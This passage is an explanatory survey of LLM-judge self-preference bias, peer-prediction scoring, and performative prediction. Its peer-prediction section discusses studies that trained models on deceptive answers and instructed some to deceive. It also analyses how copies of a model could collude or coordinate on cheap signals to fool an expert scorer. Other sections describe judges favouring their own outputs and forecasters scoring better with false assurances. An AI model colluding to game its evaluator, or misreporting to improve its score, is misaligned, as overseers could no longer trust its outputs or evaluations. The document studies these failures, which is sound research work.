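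Some models favour their own writing, and others favour writing by other models. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models as judges on pairs of answers, one of them the judge's own, that two other models had scored almost equally. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in both presentation orders 74 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19 percent of the time. From each judge's rate, the study subtracts the rate at which that judge picks a designated answer when two other models wrote the pair. The resulting score is 0.31 for LongCat and −0.23 for Claude, where a positive score means the judge favours its own answers. Eight models had clearly positive scores, and nine had clearly negative ones.

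That subtraction corrects for a judge's indecision but not for its general tastes in style, which Yang, Hu and colleagues meant it to remove. Either answer in a pair can be the designated one, so on average the rate is half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. A judge that likes bullet points and also writes in them would still appear to favour itself.

### Preference for the family

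Models from one developer often share training data and writing style, so a judge might favour answers from its developer's other models as well as its own. In the medical study, judges ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, but that figure includes each judge's ranking of its own answers.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, isolated the family effect by never showing a judge its own text. Models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judged every pairing of the families' answers in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts.

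Awuni and colleagues measured bias by comparing how much support different judges gave the same answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0 percent support, and the other judges gave them 54.4. The Yi judge gave Yi answers 49.7 percent, and the others gave them 42.1. Both families gained 7.6 points when a judge from their own family judged their answers. Across the four families, the gain ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points and averaged 6.7. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would instead show a bias of 16 points for Qwen and none for Yi. But that difference had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the family's answers, and Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

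The judges' preference for their own writing is modest compared with the effect of presentation order. Swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55 percent of pairs, and in 79 percent for the Gemma judge. Randomness alone would change it in at most half of pairs on average, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability p each time, regardless of order, gives two different verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p). The judges were therefore responding to position, and mostly chose whichever answer came first.

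Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, found a similar pattern in models that caption images. Each of 12 models scored captions from all 12. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and each writer's quality, they found that every model favoured its own captions, and some favoured those of related models. They suspect that reused components and overlapping training data are the cause.

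### The hiring study

Many job applicants use a language model to write their résumés, and many employers use one to screen them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) studied what happens when both use the same model. The study used 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. Several models each wrote a new version of the opening summary, leaving the rest of the résumé unchanged. A judge then compared two summaries of the same candidate and chose the one it rated stronger.

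Xu and colleagues report that the larger models favoured their own summaries over human ones by 67 to 82 points, after adjusting for length, tone, vocabulary and similar features. This bias is the chance that a model chooses its own summary minus the chance that it chooses the human one, so GPT-4o, at 82 points, would pick its own in 91 of 100 evenly matched pairs. Three judges also kept choosing their own summaries when human annotators thought the person's was better. Smaller models had weaker preferences, and the smallest had none.

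The judges' preference for their own writing over other models' was weak and inconsistent. DeepSeek-V3's adjusted bias towards its own summaries was 15.5 points when compared with Llama's and 12 when compared with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. None of these differences was statistically significant when human annotators were the reference, although the samples were small.

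So most of the effect seems to be a general preference for machine-written summaries. An applicant facing one of these judges would gain much more from using any capable model than from guessing which one the employer uses.

Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each simulation, the judge picked four résumés from a pool of ten, five written by people and five rewritten by the judge itself. Depending on the occupation, the rewritten résumés were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than those written by people, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. The pools contained no résumés by other models, so the simulation can't show how much of the advantage depends on the same model writing and judging the résumés. Newer models have also since replaced the ones used as judges.

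The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to tell the judge to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. The second was to take a majority vote among the judge and two very small Llama models, which had little preference of their own. The last column shows what the vote would have achieved if the two small models had chosen at random.

| Judge | Original bias | With the instruction | With two small models | With two coin tosses |
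|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 | 41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79 | 30 | 23 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 | 36 |

If two coin flips vote alongside a judge, the majority decision always has half the judge's bias, because the coins outvote the judge a quarter of the time. Much of the panel's reduction in bias could therefore come from added noise. An employer would want to know whether the panel still recognises good candidates, and can't tell that from a measure of bias alone.

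### Weighing the causes

Real differences in quality explain a large part of judges' raw preference for their own writing, at least among strong models. They can't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol and the other seven judges disagreed so much about the same answers, unless Sol was the only competent judge.

The evidence on recognition is mixed. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each choose 20 items from a list of 200 ready-made story ideas. The models repeated this 30 times, then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 51 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance.

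Without labels, the judges did not generally favour their own selections. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points above the rest, but most other judges also rated them highly. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that used just two neighbouring scores for at least 81 percent of their ratings. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points.

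The judges then saw each selection with a label naming its supposed author. Selections labelled "your own selection" averaged about 4.9, and those labelled "another language model" about 4.5, regardless of who had really made them. So judges score work higher when told it is their own. In the medical study, however, naming the author of every answer slightly reduced self-preference, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The wording may explain the difference, because a list of product names doesn't indicate which one is the judge.

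Familiarity is a better-supported explanation. In the four-family panel, judges gave text from their own family about twice the probability per word or word fragment that they gave text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added this probability to their statistical model, the family effect fell by 61 percent. Chen, Wang and colleagues came closer to an experiment by having another model rewrite all the answers in one style, which cut the excess that a small Llama model gave itself from 18.7 points to 7.2. Familiarity would also explain why Chae's judges, which had no writing to find familiar, showed no preference until they saw a label.

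None of these studies varied familiarity while holding quality constant. A text may be predictable because it is clear, and rewriting can remove differences in quality along with differences in style. Shared training data probably also affects judges' preferences through familiarity, by making related models write alike. Consistent with this, Chen, Wang and colleagues found that training two different models on the same data reduced the self-preference of both.

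### Reducing the preference

In the medical study, most of the preference remained when the authors' names were hidden. Changing the judging procedure has helped more. Yang, Hu and colleagues had judges compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then chose the answer that won on most of these criteria. Among models with a marked bias, this reduced the bias by 31.5 percent on average.

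Asking the judge to reason first is less certain to work. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that longer reasoning made judges less likely to defend their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of a benefit after correcting for guesswork. Both findings could be right, since reasoning might make a judge more accurate about everyone's answers without making it more impartial.

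*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one model family for judging, so that it never grades its own output. It also warns that this may not be enough, because different families learn from overlapping text.

Other methods combine judges. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network to adjust each judge's ratings towards the consensus of ten. Before the adjustment, the judges rated themselves from 21 percent below the other judges' average to 56 percent above it. Afterwards, the range was 15 percent below to 4 percent above, and the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

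This works when the judges' biases differ and partly cancel. Zhang and colleagues warn that if most judges share a bias, the method will strengthen it. A preference for longer answers is a likely example. In the medical study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after adjusting for who wrote it. Longer answers may be more complete, but if the judges favour length itself, a consensus of the same judges will favour it too.

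Changing the judges on a panel can also change which candidate wins. When Awuni and colleagues replaced their balanced panel with one that included a judge related to one of the candidates, 18.5 percent of the outcomes changed. They recommend judging every pair in both orders and reporting how the results change with the panel.

### When a fixed bias starts to move

If nothing depends on a judge's verdicts, its preference for its own writing is a constant error. The judge is then a fixed but biased reference point, and anyone who measures the bias can subtract it. The bias is no longer constant when the verdicts decide what future models learn from.

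Suppose half the answers in a pool are in the judge's style and half in another, and all are equally good. When the two styles meet, the judge picks its own 57 percent of the time, a tilt about as large as the average family effect. A team draws random pairs, keeps the winners and trains a new writer to reproduce the mix. If x is the share in the judge's style, the next share is

x + 0.14·x(1 − x).

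The share rises from 50 percent to 67 after five rounds and 81 after ten, without any gain in quality. Only the writers change during these rounds. If the team also trains its next judge on the pool, the favoured style becomes more familiar to the judge, and the reference moves too. A correction that subtracts the first judge's measured bias would then be out of date.

People can produce a similar effect by adapting to the judge. Xu and colleagues warn of a "lock-in", in which applicants copy the style that the dominant model rewards until that style fills the applicant pool. They simulated only one round of hiring, so the lock-in is still a prediction.

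A shortlist would increase the pressure to adapt, because it compares applicants with one another. If ten equally good applicants compete for four places, each has a 40 percent chance. The first to have the judge's model rewrite their résumé gains at the expense of the other nine, who then have a reason to do the same. Once all ten have switched, each is back at 40 percent, and the chance of anyone who returns to writing their own résumé falls below that.

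## Paying people and models to match their peers: peer prediction

Restaurant guides, online shops and universities rely on opinions they can't check. A diner who reports a good meal may have had a bad one, and a student who grades a classmate's essay may not have read it. Forming an honest opinion takes effort and mostly benefits other people, so these organisations might want to pay for it. But without correct answers to compare the opinions with, they can't tell who has earned the money.

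A later event can sometimes replace the answer key, as long as the person reporting can't influence it. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in a draft of *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, describe an admissions committee whose members can veto applicants. A member who rates an applicant badly can make the outcome match the rating by vetoing the applicant. The paper, published in 2005, proposed paying people according to how well their reports predict other people's, a method called peer prediction. The reference point is then a peer's report. One person can't change what another reports, but together the participants produce every report that the scheme uses as a reference.

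### Why paying for agreement fails

Suppose a restaurant is equally likely to be good or poor. A good one serves a good meal 85 percent of the time, and a poor one 45 percent of the time. Each diner reports "good" or "bad" and earns a point for matching another diner's report.

After a bad meal, a diner should think there is a 79 percent chance that the restaurant is poor. But even poor restaurants often serve good meals, so the next diner still has a 54 percent chance of getting one. If the next diner reports honestly and the first diner earns one point for matching that report, saying "good" earns the first diner 0.54 points on average and saying "bad" earns 0.46. Paying for agreement therefore encourages the first diner to report a bad meal as good.

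Miller and colleagues, whose numbers these are, treat each report as a prediction instead. The organiser calculates how likely each report from a second diner is, given the first diner's report, and pays the first diner

score = ln P(second diner's report | first diner's report).

| First diner's report | Predicted chance that the second reports "good" | Predicted chance of "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 0.71 | 0.29 |
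| "Bad" | 0.54 | 0.46 |

After a bad meal, an honest report has an expected score of

0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69,

while a false report of "good" has an expected score of

0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75.

The false report scores worse because it commits the diner to an overconfident prediction. Under any "proper" scoring rule, you expect the best score when the prediction matches your beliefs. The organiser does this arithmetic for the diners, and can also add a constant to make the scores positive, or scale them up to make careful attention worthwhile, without changing which report is best.

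However, the organiser has to know how often good and poor restaurants serve good meals, and how common each kind is.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, works without that knowledge. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. As *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* sets out, the first part of the score for an answer is

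ln(actual share giving that answer / geometric mean of the predicted shares).

This is positive when an answer is more common than people predicted. The second part rewards good predictions:

α × Σ actual share × ln(predicted share / actual share),

where the sum runs over all the possible answers and α sets how much prediction counts. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

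In the restaurant example, suppose a large number of diners answer and predict honestly. Those who had a good meal predict that 29 percent of reports will be "bad", and those who had a bad meal predict 46 percent. The first part of the score then depends on which kind of restaurant it is:

| Restaurant | Share reporting "bad" | Mean prediction for "bad" | Score for "bad" | Score for "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
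| Good | 15% | 31% | −0.73 | 0.22 |
| Poor | 55% | 37% | 0.38 | −0.30 |

A diner who has just had a bad meal thinks the second row is 79 percent likely, so the expected score is 0.15 for answering "bad" and −0.19 for answering "good". The bad meal has raised the diner's estimate of the share of meals that are bad. Other diners include people who had good meals, so their predictions of that share will probably be too low.

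Some evidence suggests that this works on people. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) cites an anonymous survey that asked psychologists whether they had used questionable research practices. Psychologists whose answers were scored with the truth serum admitted to more of these practices than a control group did.

The original truth serum needs very many answers to each question, which is impractical if only three students grade each essay. In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) note that a later version works with small groups but pays the maximum when everyone blindly gives the same answer.

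### When everyone says "good"

Honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium in these schemes, which means nobody can gain by lying if everyone else is honest. But a scheme can have several equilibria, and in some of them the reports are useless.

If every diner in Miller's scheme always says "good", each scores ln 0.71, or −0.34. Anyone who switched to "bad" would score −0.62, so nobody has a reason to change. The diners score higher this way than by being honest, which would average −0.63, but the organiser learns nothing about the food. If everyone always says "bad", again nobody has a reason to change, but they score lower than honest diners would.

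Dasgupta and Ghosh remove the reward for this kind of agreement by comparing reports on several tasks. A reporter gains a point for matching a peer on the same task, then loses the amount of agreement expected from how often each of them uses each answer on other tasks. For reporters i and j, the reward is

(1 if their reports on this task match, otherwise 0) − Σ Fᵢ(s) × Fⱼ(s),

where Fᵢ(s) is how often reporter i gives answer s on tasks that j hasn't done, and Fⱼ(s) is the reverse.

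Two people who always say "good" agree on every item, but they also agree across unrelated items, so each earns 1 − 1 = 0. Two people who guess at random agree half the time in both cases, so each earns 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If half the items are good and two honest reporters are each right 82 percent of the time, they agree about 70 percent of the time on the same item and 50 percent of the time across items, so each earns about 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

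For questions with two possible answers, Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no equilibrium pays more than the one in which everyone works hard and reports honestly. But if everyone works hard and swaps "good" and "bad", they agree just as often and still earn 0.2, so that equilibrium pays the same. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that a small chance of being compared with a trusted, reasonably accurate reporter removes the other equilibria, even if the organiser doesn't know which reporter that is.

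The proof assumes that people who make no effort can only guess. It doesn't consider whether they could find something else to agree about.

### The trick-or-treat experiment

Gao, Mao and colleagues tested what people do when they can choose between these equilibria. They recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to play a game with a Halloween story. A group of children visits a house that is equally likely to be type A or type B. Each child secretly receives one sweet, either M&M's or gummy bears. The probability of M&M's is 0.2 at an A house and 0.7 at a B house. A clown then asks each child which sweet they got and pays them based on everyone's claims.

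The scheme generalised Miller's earlier one. Nearly 2,000 people played, in groups of three or four that stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds. Players couldn't talk to each other, but they saw a summary of the other players' earlier claims. Each was paid $1 for taking part, plus a bonus equal to their average payment per round.

The experimenters tried four payment rules. In the first two, a player's payment depended on one other player's claim, and in the last two it depended on the claims of all three others.

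| Payment rule | Payment per round if all are honest | Payment if all name the same sweet | Games that settled on uninformative claims | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on M&M's pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 46% (all M&M's) | about 5% |
| Agreeing on either sweet pays the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% (all gummy bears) | under 4% |
| A player gains by breaking a unanimous claim | $0.90 | $0.80 | under 5% (three against one) | 0% |
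| A unanimous claim pays very little | $0.50 | $0.15 | under 2% (all M&M's) | 0% |

Under the first rule, a third of the players always claimed M&M's, whatever they had received, and another third switched to doing so. Under the second, both sweets paid equally, but 55 percent of those handed out were gummy bears. Players noticed the difference and used it to coordinate.

The last two rules discouraged uninformative agreement but didn't make players honest. Under the third rule, more than half the players used a strategy close to choosing at random. The payment tables were complicated, and the experimenters suggest that many players were still exploring them.

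In a fifth version, each person played alone and received $0.90 per round whatever they claimed. Two thirds were honest in every round. This is the most awkward result for peer prediction, because people were more honest without an incentive to be honest. However, these players also had no group to coordinate with, so the change in payment may not be the only cause.

The experiment also left out the problem that peer prediction is meant to solve, which is that honest reports can take effort. Players learned which sweet they had without doing any work, so honesty was as easy as lying. Reading an essay takes effort, and people on fixed pay might not bother. Gao, Mao and colleagues acknowledge this and also note that playing repeatedly with the same partners may create equilibria that a single round doesn't have. They suggest regrouping the players at random each round.

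### Agreeing about something easy

In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) found a weakness in schemes that penalise constant answers. Students grading essays can see an essay's length or formatting without reading it. If they all grade by length, their grades agree perfectly and still vary from essay to essay, though the grades may have nothing to do with quality.

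Suppose every student passes the longer half of the essays and fails the rest, without reading any of them. Any two students agree on every essay they share and would agree half the time across different essays, so each earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. The honest graders in the earlier example, who had to read the essays, earned only 0.2.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that no scheme can rule this out if it pays people only according to one another's reports and isn't given the distribution of honest reports in advance. Payments then depend only on patterns of agreement, which can be the same whether people report quality or length. For any such scheme, there is a situation in which everyone would earn more by reporting the signal that takes less effort to observe.

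They recommend checking some reports against a trusted source, such as a teaching assistant's grade, and paying a fixed amount for the rest. If c is the cost of grading carefully, then careful grading pays whenever

probability of a check × (reward for careful grades − reward for grades based on the cheap signal) > c.

This condition doesn't mention the other students, so a student should grade carefully whatever they do.

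Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that, under fairly natural conditions, using peer prediction on the unchecked essays never reduces the number of checks needed, for any of the applicable schemes they knew of. A small example shows why. Say that careful grades earn 2 points per essay on average, whether the organiser compares them with a teacher's grades or with those of a careful peer. For the student, the effort of reading an essay is equivalent to losing 0.5 points. Grades based on length earn 5 points when compared with those of a peer who also grades by length, and nothing on average when compared with a teacher's.

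| Payment for unchecked essays | Share of essays to check | Share to check if every reward is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount | 25% | 2.5% |
| Peer prediction | 70% | 61% |

In the second row, the checks must offset the 5 points that students can earn by agreeing about length. Raising the rewards helps little because it also raises the reward for coordinating. Fixed pay gives students no such reward for the checks to offset.

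This seems to conflict with Dasgupta and Ghosh's finding that a tiny chance of meeting a trusted reporter is enough. In their model, people who make no effort earn nothing from one another, so any chance of a reward for honest work can make effort worthwhile. When people can earn rewards without effort by agreeing on length, a tiny chance may no longer be enough.

Dasgupta and Ghosh object that random checks waste a lot of effort in a large online course. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown reply in effect that the organiser can offer larger rewards, because marks and points cost nothing to give out. Larger rewards would be harder to afford for an organiser who pays in money. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown also report that a system of checks with fixed pay worked well over three years in a large class.

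### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Several models, called participants, answer the same question. The method then assigns three roles:

- The source is the participant whose answer is being scored.
- The target is another participant.
- The expert is a separate model, often much smaller, that estimates how likely the target's answer is.

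The expert makes this estimate twice, once after reading the source's answer and once without it. The source earns

ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer).

If reading the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 10 to 20 percent, the source scores ln 2, or about 0.69. The roles rotate, and each participant's total is the sum of its scores as a source. The idea is that a participant who understands a problem can often help someone guess what others will say, including their mistakes, while a false or empty answer helps less.

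The expert's prompt describes two students called Alice and Bob. It includes three earlier questions with both students' answers, then the current question with Alice's answer. The program calculates the probability that the expert would write Bob's actual answer next, without asking the expert whether either student is right.

The subtracted term doesn't depend on what the source writes. A single source therefore has the same incentives as a diner under Miller's logarithmic score.

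The main theorem assumes that all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how answers are distributed. Honest reporting by everyone is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. A second theorem allows beliefs to differ and guarantees that, with enough participants and experts, there is a high probability that no one can gain more than a small amount ε by being the only one to lie. With four possible answers, ε = 0.1, a 5 percent chance of failure, and the two constants that limit how much beliefs vary adding up to 1, the formula requires about 720 participants and 720 experts. The training experiment used four participants and one expert.

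### Training an 8B model with a tiny expert

For that experiment, Qiu and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They first trained it on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, and then tried to repair the model with peer prediction. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B acted as participants, one of them instructed to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, a model with 0.135 billion parameters and no extra training for the job.

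The questions came from a collection of about 37,000 covering mathematics, science, law and other subjects. For each question, the researchers paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones. They trained the model on 120,000 of these pairs with direct preference optimisation and used the correct answers only to measure the results.

This recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than training on the verdicts of a language-model judge, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

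Qiu and colleagues then tested how well the two methods detect deception without any training. Judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked with a size gap of more than 100 times. Their explanation is that a weak expert has to rely on the source, while a strong expert can solve the question itself and learns little from the source. A misleading answer therefore does more damage to a weak expert's prediction, which lowers the source's score more.

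The advantage reverses with larger experts. In another test, with participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the researchers measured how strongly each method's scores correlated with whether answers were correct.

| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
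| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

The largest judge was the best predictor in the table, and peer prediction with an expert of the same size tended to favour wrong answers. These correlations look low partly because each answer is either right or wrong. When the researchers averaged results by subject, the correlation between peer-prediction scores and accuracy was 0.50 overall and 0.80 in mathematics, but −0.56 in general knowledge.

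So the choice of expert matters a great deal, and nothing in the method reveals a bad choice. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several experts on a small set of tasks with known answers. That is sensible, but it means the method still needs an outside check to set it up.

### When every copy changes at once

The equilibrium result is about whether one participant can gain by lying while the others stay honest. If the participants are copies of one model in training, that situation never arises, because an update that makes one copy lie makes the others lie too. Qiu and colleagues state that their theorems cover deception by one participant but not collusion.

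The main theorem does have some bearing on joint changes, because it compares honesty with every other equilibrium. But it shows only that no other equilibrium earns a higher reward, which allows ties. If every copy swaps true answers for false ones by a consistent, reversible rule, each copy's answer remains as informative about the others as before. An expert that has learned the rule would give the copies the same reward as honest participants.

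The comparison also assumes that the expert knows how the participants are behaving. To see what can happen if it doesn't, suppose in the restaurant example that copies of one model report on meals and that the expert has the correct probabilities for honest reports.

| What every copy does | Average score if the expert still expects honesty | Average score once the expert has learned the habit |
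|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Always says "good" | 0.09 | 0 |
| Always says "bad" | 0.28 | 0 |

If the expert doesn't adapt, the copies score highest by always answering "bad", because agreement scores higher when the expert had given the shared answer a low probability. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the expert's parameters stayed fixed, so it could adapt only by reading each participant's three earlier answers. The paper includes a score for training experts to give accurate probabilities, but the experiments didn't use it.

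Training can also drift into a false consensus. Suppose each update treats the other copies' reports as constant, and the model sometimes says "good" after a bad meal. If it does so less than about 20 percent of the time, honesty still has the higher expected score, and training reduces the lying. Above that, so many peers say "good" that lying scores better, and each update makes it more common. Whether the model ends up honest therefore depends on how honest it is at the start, much as the result of majority-vote training depends on which answer is most common at the start.

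The 8B experiment couldn't reveal either problem. The researchers scored all the answers once, before the repair began, so the peers' answers were a fixed reference that the trained model couldn't change. Three of the four participants were also honest. The result does show that the score can pick out good answers from a mostly honest group.

Qiu and colleagues varied the number of deceptive participants. With Mistral-7B as the expert, honest answers scored higher when one of the four participants was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, SmolLM-360M, honest answers still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. Even then, a participant that switched to deception on its own generally lowered its score, as the theorem suggests.

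They also checked whether the method merely rewards answers that resemble the majority's. Small experts still did better than large ones when the participants came from different model families and when honest and deceptive models were equally common. The same was true for a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback, without instructions to deceive.

These tests are reassuring about mixed groups, but they cover only a mild form of collusion. The researchers told each deceptive participant to write a convincing false answer, but didn't train the participants to make their false answers predict one another. Training copies together for a higher score would reward them for learning to do this. The copies could also coordinate on something that takes little effort, like the students who graded by length. For example, an irrelevant feature of the question might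 determine which of several stock arguments they use. A strong expert might work out this rule from the question, and the source's answer would then add no information. A weak expert probably couldn't, so the source would earn a reward for revealing which argument the target had used.

Occasional questions with known answers would help here, as they do in a classroom, because a shared rule for choosing stock arguments can make the copies predictable to one another but doesn't make their answers match the known ones.

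## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Peer prediction scores people against one another because nobody can observe the right answer. Anyone can eventually compare a forecast with what happened, but people often act on the forecast before the event, and it then helps to produce the outcome that determines its score.

Suppose a bank's model rates a loan applicant as a high default risk. The bank then charges a high interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay and a default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) used this example in the paper that introduced the term "performative prediction" for predictions that influence what they predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, who co-wrote that paper, later wrote the survey that splits a model's loss into learning and steering.

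### Stable and optimal models

Let θ stand for a model's parameters. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. In performative prediction they come from D(θ), the distribution that appears once people respond to model θ. The rule that assigns a distribution to each model is the distribution map. Now let

R(θ, φ) = the average loss of model θ on data from D(φ).

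A model s is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that s produces:

R(s, s) ≤ R(θ, s) for every θ.

A model o is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when every model faces the data that it produces itself:

R(o, o) ≤ R(θ, θ) for every θ.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with biased coins. Each coin carries a mark X, either +1 or −1, which shows which way it leans. The model predicts that the chance of heads is ½ + θX, but the prediction influences the coin, so the true chance is

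½ + μX + εθX.

Here μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the strength of the prediction's influence. With squared-error loss, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

With μ = 0.1, ε = 0.3 and a coin marked +1, the stable model predicts heads with probability 64.3 percent, which matches how often the coin lands heads. The optimal model predicts 75 percent, but the coin lands heads only 67.5 percent of the time. The optimal model still has the lower average squared error, 0.225 compared with 0.230, because its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

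Retraining stops changing a model only when the model is stable, meaning it is already the best one for the data it produces. To find the optimal model, training has to count the model's effect on the data as part of its performance.

Stability is also much easier to check than optimality, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. You collect data while the model is in use and see whether any other model fits that data better. You can't check optimality this way, because data gathered under one model doesn't show how people would respond to another.

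### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The three constants have the following meanings:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data distribution can move when the parameters change by one unit. The distance between two distributions is the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other.
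- γ, the strong convexity, is the least curvature of the loss. If γ is large, the loss rises steeply on both sides of the best model, so it takes a big change in the data to shift that model.
- β, the smoothness, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. If β is large, a small change in the data can shift the best model a long way.

Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, and by exactly ε for the coin. Starting from θ = 0, repeated retraining gives 0.1, 0.13 and 0.139, approaching 0.143.

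When a forecast has little influence on the outcome, the forecaster also gains little by steering that outcome. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where ε measures how strongly the model influences the data, L limits how fast the loss changes with the data, and γ is the strong convexity of the loss.

If any one of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, an event happens if and only if its forecast probability is below ½. A forecast of 1 prevents the event, so retraining changes the forecast to 0. That causes the event, so retraining changes the forecast back to 1, and the cycle repeats forever. No forecast is stable. The optimal forecast is ½, although announcing it prevents the event.

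Sudden jumps like this can easily happen in practice. If a school gives extra help only to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, two students with almost identical predictions can have different prospects.

### A forecast of a bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study forecasters who know how the public will respond and want the best expected score. One of their examples is a newspaper that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. In a simpler version, the newspaper publishes a probability p, some readers withdraw their money, and the true probability of a run becomes

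q = 0.1 + 0.6p.

The only self-consistent forecast is 25 percent, since 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25. If the newspaper scores its forecaster by squared error, the expected error is

q(1 − q) + (q − p)².

The term q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the event is, and (q − p)² measures how inaccurate the forecast is.

| Published forecast p | True probability q | Uncertainty | Inaccuracy | Expected squared error |
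|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.0900 | 0.0100 | 0.1000 |
| 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.1344 | 0.0036 | 0.1380 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.2400 | 0.0100 | 0.2500 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.2100 | 0.0900 | 0.3000 |

The accurate forecast has nearly twice the expected error of a false assurance that there will be no run. Announcing a probability of 0 calms readers, which makes the outcome more predictable. The reduced uncertainty lowers the expected error by 0.0975, while the forecast's inaccuracy adds only 0.01.

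A forecaster that treats q as given and keeps correcting itself would instead drift toward 25 percent, the accurate forecast in this example. Starting at 0, it would move to 10 percent, then 16, then 19.6, and so on. Steering would lead it away from the accurate forecast.

The false forecast makes a run less likely only because of the numbers in this example. If q were 0.3 + 0.6p, the accurate forecast would be 75 percent and the best-scoring forecast would be 100 percent, which would raise the true chance of a run to 90 percent. The expected errors would again be 0.1875 and 0.10. The score improves when the outcome becomes more certain, whether or not the bank survives.

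### Why proper scoring rules fail

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster with no influence on the event does best by reporting an honest probability. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every strictly proper rule can lose this property when the forecast affects the event, even if the effect is weak and there is only one accurate forecast.

A small change to the accurate forecast shows why. If the newspaper prints 24 percent instead of 25, the true probability falls to 24.4 percent. The inaccuracy lowers the reward by 0.000016, but the reduced uncertainty raises it by about 0.003. The loss from a small inaccuracy is proportional to the square of its size, while the gain from influence is proportional to the size itself. The accurate forecast can be the best one only if a small change in it has no first-order effect on the uncertainty, for example because the forecast is exactly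 50 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this has probability zero if the public's response is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions.

The size of the misreport depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who announces a 0 percent chance of a bank run that then happens. In the bank example, the forecast that scores best under this rule is about 5 percent, when the true chance is about 13 percent.

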